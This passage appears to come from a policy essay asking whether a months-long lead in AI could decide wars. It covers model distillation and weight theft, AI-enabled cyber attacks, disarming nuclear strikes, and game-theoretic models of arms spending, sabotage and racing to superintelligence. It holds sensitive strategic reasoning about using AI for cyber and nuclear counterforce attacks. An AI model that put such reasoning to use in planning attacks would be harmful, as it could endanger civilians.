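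His example makes distillation look cheaper than it is. He writes that in 2023 Stanford researchers distilled Meta's Llama model for $600, compared with the $82,000 it cost to train Llama. But the researchers started with Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 was on top of the $82,000.

Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged about 76%, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. The public versions of those American models have safeguards against harmful cyber requests, so their answers may contain few good examples of attacks for a developer to copy.

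Theft could remove a lead faster, because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the whole model at once. But the thief still needs chips to run it. If one side can run ten times as many copies of the same model as the other, it can analyse more images and attempt more attacks.

Ideas spread without theft. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published its method. Just knowing that an approach works can save a rival months of trying others.

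Open weights shorten the fielding delay as well as the model lead. An army can run an open model on its own computers and adapt it to a particular job, and the developer can't withdraw it later, none of which is true of a closed model used through the cloud. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. The attacker would probably need many of those attempts, since DeepSeek's model was clearly worse at the test.

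However, the best open models are too large for most weapons. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a full server scored 10 points below. A drone or armoured vehicle has to use an even smaller model, whichever country built it. For those weapons, the lead that matters is in small, efficient models and the chips that run them, and most published estimates don't measure that lead.

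### How the leader stays ahead

Computing power is the most obvious advantage. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's next AI chip should perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. In late 2026 the United States tightened rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases as a result.

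Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, doubts that chip controls can keep the United States ahead for long, because Chinese researchers are getting better at adapting models to Chinese hardware. The delays at Zhipu are evidence against his view, but that evidence covers only a few months. Controls could easily slow Chinese companies now while giving them a strong reason to build a chip industry that the United States can't restrict.

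Operational data is harder to copy than a general model, since an army can't buy footage of its enemy's camouflaged vehicles from a data supplier. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to keep retraining models on fresh data from the places where its forces operate and to run automatic safety checks on each version. An army with a slightly worse general model could still have better target recognition if it had thousands of hours of relevant video and its rival had none.

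He also proposes secrecy. The Pentagon would place staff in AI companies to learn what new models can do, and the armed forces would get any breakthrough before the public did. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so delaying public release would delay copying. If rivals normally need four months to copy a model, three months of exclusive access would extend the lead to seven months.

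Those three months matter little if the Pentagon then needs three years to field the capability, so the first half of Elbaum's plan depends heavily on the second. He accepts that access to the best models is not enough without successful integration. But he also calls military superiority a "derivative" of superiority in AI models, which overstates the connection if armies take such different lengths of time to adopt the models.

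AI companies can protect their models without delaying their release. In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and some companies hide the reasoning their models produce before an answer. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. These measures slow copying, but they don't help the leader's own armed forces adopt the models sooner.

### Software that needs only weeks

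The argument that adoption takes years fits drones and targeting networks much better than cyber tools. A cyber unit needs a model, computers and a target it can reach, but not a factory or thousands of newly trained soldiers. It can start testing a better model the day the model arrives. Perez told The Cipher Brief that armed forces already use AI for intelligence and planning, so there too they could replace an old model without rebuilding everything around it.

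A lead in models is much more likely to become a lead in fielded forces when fielding is quick. If both sides take about a month to field a new cyber tool, and each side's delay has a standard deviation of one month, a side whose models are five months ahead has a more than 99.9% chance of fielding the tool first. For the three-year project described earlier, that chance was 62%.

The gap between rivals' tools can also be large. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious kind of attack. The leading American models succeeded with 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 with none. If the result held for real targets, an attacker using Kimi K3 couldn't make up the difference just by trying more often.

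The advantage may continue after the rival reaches the leader's old level, because the leader's models will have improved in the meantime. Each capability might be exclusive for only six months, but whenever a war began, the leader would have models about six months newer than the rival's. As on the cyber ranges, that would matter most if only the newer models could defeat the enemy's defences.

Even software that can be fielded quickly depends on preparation that takes time. A cyber unit may spend months getting into an important military network before it uses its best tool, and a government may hesitate to use a tool the enemy could study and copy. Planning software needs current information about both sides' forces, and commanders have to trust its advice enough to change their plans. A military that has done this work can benefit from a better model within weeks, but one that hasn't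 may wait years, even if its own country built the model.

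## Whether a short lead in very advanced AI could be decisive

Some writers expect a short lead to matter much more once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people can, or superintelligence, which would be far better at it than anyone. They think the lead could then become a decisive advantage, meaning one large enough to defeat or coerce a rival whatever the rival does. No battle or experiment can settle this yet, so the evidence consists of arguments.

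### The case for decisiveness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that if AI improves fast enough, a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

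Technology wasn't the only reason for that result. In Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting, the Americans lost most of their vehicles when the Iraqis avoided two errors they had made in the real battle. This makes the battle a weaker example, but it weakens the argument less, because a skilled army with 1915 weapons would probably have had no chance against one with 1945 weapons.

The argument that a short lead could be decisive depends on four premises. AI has to speed up research enough to turn a lead of months into a large gap in capability. The leader has to turn that gap into weapons or cyber attacks before the rival catches up. Those weapons or attacks have to defeat everything the rival could use in reply, including its nuclear forces. Finally, the leader's government has to be confident enough to act, and acting has to achieve its goals.

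Later versions make weaker claims. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that would exploit so many weaknesses at once that the victim couldn't strike back in cyberspace. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans.

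Mitre also told the senators that, historically, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it. A wonder weapon, by contrast, would favor whoever developed it first. He presents both as possibilities to plan for and advises the government to let military operators experiment with new models and look for routes to a wonder weapon.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, accepts that destroying a major power's nuclear forces in a surprise attack is nearly impossible today, but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

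### How faster research multiplies a lead

When progress is steady, a six-month lead always makes the leader the same multiple more capable than the follower, about 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every four months. If progress accelerates, that multiple grows even if the lead stays at six months.

Suppose AI begins to do much of the leader's research, and progress becomes five times as fast for a year before it runs into some limit and returns to its old pace. The follower goes through the same burst six months later. This original calculation shows the gap between them:

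| Months since the leader's burst began | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Gap in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 18 |
| 6 | 181 | 30 |
| 12 | 181 | 30 |
| 15 | 23 | 18 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 6 |

For half a year, a six-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. Then it shrinks again, so the leader has to use its advantage within about a year. If the burst of faster progress lasted longer, so would the advantage. A follower with fewer chips might have a slower burst and fall further behind, while one that stole the leader's model could catch up almost immediately.

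The military value of even a ratio of 181 depends on how much a whole force gains from better models. If a 1% improvement in models makes the force 0.3% stronger, as in an earlier example, the leader's force becomes 4.8 times as strong as an otherwise equal rival's. If the same improvement makes the force only 0.03% stronger, the leader's force becomes 17% stronger than the rival's and, at *m* = 5, wins about 69% of engagements, which is a useful advantage but far from a decisive one.

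The Gulf War comparison also requires research to speed up greatly. A century of progress in a decade means research at ten times the old pace. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive has named the same factor as a goal for chemistry and materials science. At that pace, a lead of two or three years amounts to the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's comparison, but a lead of six months amounts to only five years. For six months to amount to 20 to 30 years, research would have to move at 40 to 60 times the old pace.

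A new weapon also has to be tested and produced, and troops have to be trained to use it. If research and design normally take four years and these other steps take six, AI that makes only research and design ten times as fast would cut the total from ten years to 6.4. Better simulations and robotic factories could shorten the other steps, but a lead of a few months would still end long before the weapon was ready. Software largely avoids these delays, which is one reason the argument that a short lead could be decisive relies so heavily on cyber attacks.

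Measurements from 2026 don't show a burst of this kind. The trends that Epoch AI and AISI fitted to results since late 2024 are very fast, but they describe growth at a constant rate, so a constant lead in time stays a constant ratio in capability.

These figures don't rule out a contribution from AI. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, and progress might have slowed without that help. If progress suddenly sped up inside a company using unreleased models, public tests would also be late to show it. For science more broadly, Pruet and colleagues thought the case that AI has a substantial effect was getting stronger, but found very few measurements of it. They also quote two sceptics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI could slow science by making wrong theories predict well enough that researchers keep them.

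### Gradual gains and sudden thresholds

Whether a short lead matters also depends on how smoothly new abilities appear. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* doubts that there will be a single moment when AGI arrives and solves problems that armed forces couldn't solve before. AI might simply keep improving, and armed forces would adopt some of the improvements.

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior security officials and other experts for a paper published through OpenAI. They treat whether a short lead could be decisive as an open technical question. If AI's benefits grow gradually with the resources put into it, a rival that is slightly behind has time to respond. If the benefits come in abrupt jumps, the side that reaches a threshold first might gain an advantage that the other can't counter. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary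 at a few things, such as cyber security, and ordinary at the rest.

OpenAI has an interest in governments treating its technology as strategically important, but the paper does not predict which case will occur. The paper's most original contribution is to explain how a threshold could arise in military planning.

Some moves look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. Suppose an army can switch to a faster supply route, but the seventh decision after the switch will leave it cut off. A planner that can reliably work out the consequences of only six decisions takes the route. A planner that can work out seven avoids it, or tricks an opponent into taking it. A one-decision improvement helps with this trap only if it takes the planner from six to seven.

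Planning many moves ahead works well in chess, where both players see the whole board. In war, a planner has to guess what the enemy knows and will do. If it predicts each enemy decision correctly 80% of the time, it gets seven in a row right only 21% of the time. At 90%, that rises to 48%. Better prediction helps a great deal over a long sequence, but even the better planner gets at least one of the seven decisions wrong more than half the time.

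### Randomising, adapting and digging in

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even a very intelligent machine would have trouble winning a major war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), he accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages but thinks it is easy to overstate them.

Weisiger's first argument concerns unpredictability. Suppose an attacker can land on either of two beaches, and the defender can hold only one of them strongly. If the attacker tosses a coin, even a superintelligent defender will guess right only half the time. In such contests, he argues, a perfect intelligence will still lose a significant share of the time. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 could have failed if the French had understood it sooner. An AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

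However, tossing a coin hides the attacker's choice only until the ships sail, and better sensors might reveal it before they arrive. Randomising also doesn't change the quality of the forces. If the defender wins 95% of the time when it guesses right and 60% when it guesses wrong, it still wins about 78% overall when it guesses right half the time. Perfect play in poker also involves randomising, and in principle it would have protected the four leading professionals who played the program Libratus in 2017. Libratus clearly beat them because they didn't know how to play perfectly.

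Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find, much as researchers found one in the Go program KataGo. Any weapon that gave one side a clear advantage would become the other side's main target, and countermeasures would follow, as they have in Ukraine. This objection is good if the leader needs to use its advantage for months, but much weaker if the leader makes a single surprise attack that is over before the victim can adapt.

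On land, troops who disperse, hide and trade territory for time are very hard to break through. An AI that could simulate the battle perfectly might find the route through their defences that would bring the fewest losses, but Weisiger points out that the losses would still be heavy. He expects well-supplied positions to become even harder to take when their defenders have advanced AI. He takes seriously the possibility that AI could find troops wherever they hid, but the sensors this requires would also expose attackers, who have to leave cover to advance.

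Finally, he argues that firepower in a war between major powers is so heavy that few systems survive for long on the battlefield, so even the best AI depends on factories to replace its drones and sensors. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build more robots, and that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year.

Even in that scenario, a short lead adds little. If two equal economies both reach growth of 30% a year, and one gets there six months earlier, its output is only 14% larger than it would be without the head start. A two-year head start makes it 69% larger. China already manufactures more than the United States, so an American lead of six months might not make up the difference. Production could still be decisive if growth were much faster, or if the follower never managed to automate its factories.

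### The exception for cyber operations

Weisiger concedes most on cyber operations, which he calls the most plausible area for AGI to do much better than people. A cyberattack needs no new factories, can hit many targets at once and may be over before the victim understands it.

Weisiger doubts that a cyber attack by an AGI would leave an enemy defenceless. Cyber attacks have never disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had strong reason to try this in Ukraine. Countries also air-gap their most important systems, which means keeping them physically disconnected from other networks. Weisiger says an AGI would have no reliable way to get around that.

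Malware can reach computers that have no internet connection. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, did so, probably on infected USB drives. But Stuxnet attacked one kind of equipment after long preparation, while a disarming attack would have to get into many isolated systems and work in all of them at about the same time. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine are also limited evidence about the capabilities of very advanced AI, because they show what human hackers could do with weaker AI.

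The advantage might not last either. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, calls the advantage of being first "significant but perishable". A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, so the leader's best opportunity comes before its rival has a similar model and has had time to fix its own software.

James Fearon, another sceptical political scientist, makes much the same concession as Weisiger. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he says that a side able to remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems could fight much more effectively, at least for a short time. He isn't sure whether this is realistic. If both sides could get into each other's networks, neither would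 know whether its own weapons would work, and he suggests that this might make both more cautious.

A cyber attack that blinds the enemy, followed immediately by a conventional attack, is therefore probably the most plausible way for a lead of months to decide a war. This fits the results from AISI's Zero Energy range, though the range was a single network with no security team rather than a country's entire military.

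### What a disarming nuclear strike would have to achieve

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a decisive advantage, because a country that has them can still destroy its enemy's cities while losing a war. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States. Its nuclear weapons still make an invasion extremely dangerous.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robotic factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

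The attacker would have to destroy every submarine at sea, every launcher hidden in a forest or tunnel, and every bomber that could take off, all at nearly the same time. This original calculation gives the chance of destroying everything if each attack succeeds independently:

| Targets | 90% success against each | 99% success against each | 99.9% success against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
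| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | Almost 0% | 13% | 82% |

A slightly better AI could greatly increase the chance of a perfect strike. Against 200 targets, raising the success rate for each target from 99% to 99.9% increases that chance from 13% to 82%.

But an 82% chance of success is still far too low when failure could mean losing several cities. Suppose a government thinks that such a loss would be 100 times as bad as a successful strike would be good. It should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1%. With 200 targets, the attack on each one would need a success rate of about 99.995%.

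The attacker would also have to know that its success rate was that high. As Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse the real operation, which depends on thousands of uncertain steps. An AI could simulate it, but the simulation would rest on assumptions that nobody could check. If there is a 5% chance that a single problem, such as a decoy that fools every sensor, ruins the whole plan, then the chance of retaliation is at least 5%, however well each attack would otherwise work.

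The defender can make this harder by building decoys, moving launchers at random, keeping bombers in the air and disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly. Fearon notes that if submarines at sea became easy to detect, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships that hunt submarines couldn't reach them.

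He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be impossible even for a quantum computer. This argument has the same weakness as RAND's other argument about computational difficulty, since an attacker may need only a good approximate answer. Decoys and the lack of testing are much stronger reasons for doubt.

One serious problem for defenders is that submarines last for decades. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned *Columbia*-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

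The paper mentions that AI might give one navy a decisive advantage by helping it develop better sensors for detecting metal hulls. Superconducting sensors are very sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a hull, but they have to be kept extremely cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI is starting to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared. Even after a discovery, a navy would have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean. Its rival might notice, and would have time to build decoys or more mobile launchers.

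The best reply is that the attacker doesn't have to destroy every enemy weapon before it can be launched. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that missiles fired from submarines near the enemy's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. Missile defences would then intercept whatever survived.

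Missile defences reduce the danger, but they too would have to be perfect to remove it. If five missiles survive and the defence stops each one 90% of the time, it stops all five only 59% of the time. At 99%, it stops all five 95% of the time, leaving a 5% chance of losing at least one city. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Fearon suggests that a country facing excellent missile defences could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory in advance, or use undersea drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences.

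Aschenbrenner also raises the possibility of deactivating nuclear weapons remotely. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the first nuclear bombs contained no computers, and that missiles can work with 1950s technology. Communications links are a more realistic target, but Fearon expects such damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored.

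A disarming strike must work almost perfectly against an opponent that is trying to prevent it, so being better than the rival is not enough. A lead of months seems very unlikely to suffice. A lead of a decade might, and nothing here proves that such a strike will always be impossible.

### What the leader could gain

The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a country's survival much better than its smaller interests. Fearon compares major war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He thinks a serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can win even if its army is weaker, so having the better army, with or without AI, is less of a guarantee of winning than it was before nuclear weapons.

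Neither side may be willing to risk much over a small territory, in which case a conventional advantage could decide the result. Fearon accepts that AI might help a country seize or hold such territory if it exploits the technology first. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could disable American forces early. A short lead could therefore decide a limited war without giving the leading country the power to dictate terms to a nuclear rival.

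Like Lindsay, Weisiger points to Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that military superiority may not bring the political result the stronger side wants. He expects AI propaganda to do little to change this, since people who suspect a message comes from an enemy's AI may resist more strongly.

His examples are about governing a conquered country, though, and a country with a decisive advantage might only want its rival to give something up. History gives some reason to doubt that this would work either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. But the American arsenal was small then, and a superintelligent AI might make threats more precise and easier to believe.

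### Which premises anyone can test

The first premise, that AI multiplies its developers' lead, is the easiest to check. Companies could give a random half of their research teams access to their newest model and compare the results of the two groups. Outsiders can track whether the best models improve faster than growth in computing power and staff would explain. If the leader's advantage in capability also grew while its lead in months stayed the same, that would be good evidence of the pattern in the table above.

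Tests can also partly show how quickly AI produces usable military technology. Pruet and colleagues want large studies of how the best models affect scientific progress. Armed forces could record how long each new discovery takes to become a working weapon, and how long their units then take to use it well. The first measurement would show whether production and testing are what limit the pace. Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how they assimilate it, and that a force that can't do this won't benefit from the AI available to it.

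Cyber attacks are easier to test than new weapons. A government can copy its own military networks, including the air-gapped ones, and have the newest models attack the copies while a trained security team defends them. Repeating the test with models of different ages would show how much a six-month lead helps an attacker. But the government would learn mostly about its own weaknesses, since it can't build an accurate copy of an enemy network it has never seen.

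The same problem limits tests of nuclear forces, so tests give the least support to the premise that needs the highest confidence. A navy can test whether a new sensor detects its own submarines, but not how well the sensor would work against a rival's submarines and decoys in a war, or whether a thousand separate attacks would all succeed in the same few minutes.

No one can test how a rival's leaders would respond to an ultimatum, but governments may act on their beliefs about AI anyway. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard a race driven by that belief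 as a serious danger in its own right.

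## What follows for spending, safety and preventive attack

Rivals who believe that a small edge decides wars have reason to spend more, cut more corners on safety and strike sooner than rivals who don't. In most simple models, the size of these incentives depends heavily on how steeply the chance of winning rises with relative strength.

### How much two equal rivals spend

Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth *V*, such as control of a disputed region. Country A spends *y* on its forces and country B spends *z*. If we use the contest function with spending in place of strength, A's chance of winning is

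*p* = *y*^*m* / (*y*^*m* + *z*^*m*)

and its expected gain is *pV* − *y*. When A spends a little more, *p* rises at a rate of *m* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *y*. A should therefore keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected prize:

*V* × *m* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *y* = 1

B faces the same calculation, so both spend the same amount and *p* is one half. Then *p* × (1 − *p*) is a quarter, and each side spends *mV*/4. These are the results for a prize worth 100:

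| *m* | Each side spends | Each side's chance of winning | Each side's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

A steeper contest makes both countries spend more, but neither gains an advantage because their spending cancels out. At *m* = 2, their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

Both countries would be better off if they agreed to spend half as much, but each could then gain by cheating. At *m* = 1, if both keep the agreement, each spends 12.5 and expects to gain 37.5. If B keeps it and A cheats, A does best by spending about 23. A's expected gain then rises to 42 and B's falls to 23, which is less than the 25 B would have expected without an agreement.

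The formula stops working above *m* = 2. At *m* = 3, it implies that each country would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, but either would do better by spending nothing. No fixed level of spending is stable in such steep contests, so each country has to make its spending unpredictable. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) collects proofs that the rivals still spend, on average, the full value of the prize between them.

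The *m* in this calculation describes how money affects the chance of winning, so it can be much lower than the *m* for a battle. Suppose *m* is 5 in battle, and spending 1% more on AI makes a force 0.3% stronger. The *m* for spending is then 1.5, and each rival spends 37.5. If the same 1% makes the force only 0.03% stronger, each spends 3.75. In this example, the sensible budget changes by a factor of ten depending on how much AI strengthens the whole force, which nobody has measured.

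Not all of this spending is wasted. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of this research, points out that countries often use arms to bargain and deter without fighting. A country that stopped arming could lose a great deal in negotiations even without a war. Some military AI also has civilian uses, which this model leaves out.

### Attacking before the rival gets stronger

A country that expects to fall behind could attack while the two sides are still equal. Fearon and Robert Powell, another political scientist, explain such preventive attacks as the result of a commitment problem. Two countries can usually find a deal that both prefer to war. But if one is about to become stronger, it will be able to demand a better deal later, and it can't make a binding promise not to. The other may then fight now, even though such a promise would have left both better off.

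Suppose A expects B's relative strength to rise by 20%:

| *m* | A's chance of winning now | A's chance after B's gain | A's loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 5 | 50% | 29% | 21 points |
| 10 | 50% | 14% | 36 points |

In the bargaining model, B will never concede a larger share of the prize than its chance of losing plus its cost of war. If A cares mostly about the long run, it does better to attack now when its loss from waiting exceeds the two sides' combined cost of war, measured as a share of the prize. At *m* = 1, a combined cost of 5% is enough to make A wait, but at *m* = 10 it has to be 36%.

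A starts with a 50% chance of winning and can't lose more than that. By this reasoning, two equal countries should never fight a preventive war if their losses from fighting would exceed half the value of what they are fighting over, however large *m* is. Losses would exceed that in almost any war between nuclear powers over limited stakes. The argument is less reassuring if A expects B to gain a decisive advantage, because A might then be fighting for its own survival or independence.

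The table also treats B's gain as permanent. Most of the new weapons in Ukraine lost much of their advantage within about a year. A country that expects to catch up that quickly has much less reason to start a war, unless it thinks B will attack in the meantime.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A state loses far less by sabotaging a rival than by going to war, so sabotage can be tempting even when a preventive war would be foolish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. If one state tried to get superintelligence alone, its rivals could secretly disrupt the project and, if that failed, attack the data centres it relied on. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured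 destruction.

A's threat of sabotage is more believable the more A thinks it would lose by doing nothing. Suppose sabotage would halve B's 20% gain. This would raise A's later chance of winning from 45% to 48% at *m* = 1, but from 14% to 28% at *m* = 10. If the harm to A from sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, is equivalent to losing 5 percentage points, sabotage is worth doing only at *m* = 10. B therefore has little reason to fear sabotage if it thinks A doesn't expect a small lead to matter.

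An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, while a saboteur has to act before its rival has done anything clearly hostile. Companies train commercial chatbots and potentially dangerous models in the same kind of data centre, so governments may disagree about when a bid for superintelligence has begun. A rival that kept copies of its models elsewhere might lose only a few weeks of work. Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

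Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the possible steps of escalation clear in advance, which would reduce the last danger. Sabotage can deter even if it might fail. A government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that has even a one in three chance of being ruined.

Another objection is that the winner of an AI race may not get a decisive advantage. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether it would in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and Weisiger's arguments also give reason for doubt. If the advantage would not be decisive, a rival loses less by letting the project continue, so the threat of sabotage would be less believable but also less necessary. The threat works best when governments are convinced that a short lead would be decisive, which is also when they have the strongest reason to race.

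### Why close rivals take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI is safe. If it isn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

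Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the follower considers losing as bad as a disaster, it will do so whenever the leader's safety level is above 0.2. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is therefore 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With no lead at all, disaster is certain. If losing to a safe rival is half as good as winning, the leader can choose a level of 0.4 and still win.

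A larger lead makes the race safer in this model because the leader can give up some of its lead to take precautions. But the model is an extreme case because the team with the higher score always wins, as if *m* were infinite, and no team has any other reason to be careful.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the result uncertain and allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. If both choose the same, the leader's chance of getting superintelligence first is

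*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*))

where *Δ* is its lead in capability and *σ* is the amount of uncertainty. This is Hirshleifer's difference formula, and a small *σ* makes the curve steep. *P* is the probability of winning the race to superintelligence, not of winning a war.

The model accounts for war through *W*, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and partly reflects how quickly the winner could turn its AI into military power. *C* is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely. A country that races gains an advantage over a rival that pauses, but if the racing country wins, both face a 15% chance of catastrophe.

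Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. In "Preemption", racing is the only stable outcome. In "Trust", both countries would pause if each expected the other to, but both would race otherwise. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. This table applies their formulas to countries that see the race as winner-takes-all (*W* = 1), with *σ* = 0.1:

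| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Equal rivals | Leader has a 73% chance | Leader has an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| 4 | Trust | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Close rivals race because racing can easily change who wins. If two rivals are equal and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. A leader that already has an 88% chance would raise it only to 97% by racing, which may not be worth a 15% risk of catastrophe.

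The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' work suggest that a small lead can be more dangerous than no lead. At *C* = 2, two exactly equal countries could both pause if they trusted each other. When the leader's chance is 73%, trust isn't enough, because the follower does better by racing whatever the leader does. Roussel and colleagues describe racing as dominant when countries are nearly equal, which doesn't quite match these results.

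Steepness matters a great deal here too. In the table's version of the model, equal rivals are sure to pause only if *C* is above about 8.9. Doubling *σ* to 0.2, which makes a given lead matter less, reduces this threshold to 2.2. Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 while keeping *σ* at 0.1 reduces it to 5.9.

These numbers depend on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, not on any measurement. The researchers also describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one country always wins. If superintelligence might be impossible, both countries could spend heavily and get nothing.

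They argue that governments increasingly worry about losing control, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit that year, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this trend can reverse. Public concern is also weak evidence of the value of *C* that a president would use in a crisis.

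### How steepness affects the speed of development

Companies face similar incentives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three American AI companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

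Gan's measure of steepness is the contest sensitivity, *κ*. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. Gan's main value is 0.075, so a six-month lead gives a company a 61% chance against one rival. This is how the results change with *κ*:

| Assumption | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving first brings no advantage (*κ* = 0) | 55 months | 12% |
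| *κ* half as large | 29 months | 49% |
| Main value of *κ* | 18 months | 75% |
| *κ* twice as large | 15 months | 81% |
| One common speed for all three companies | 69 months | 6% |

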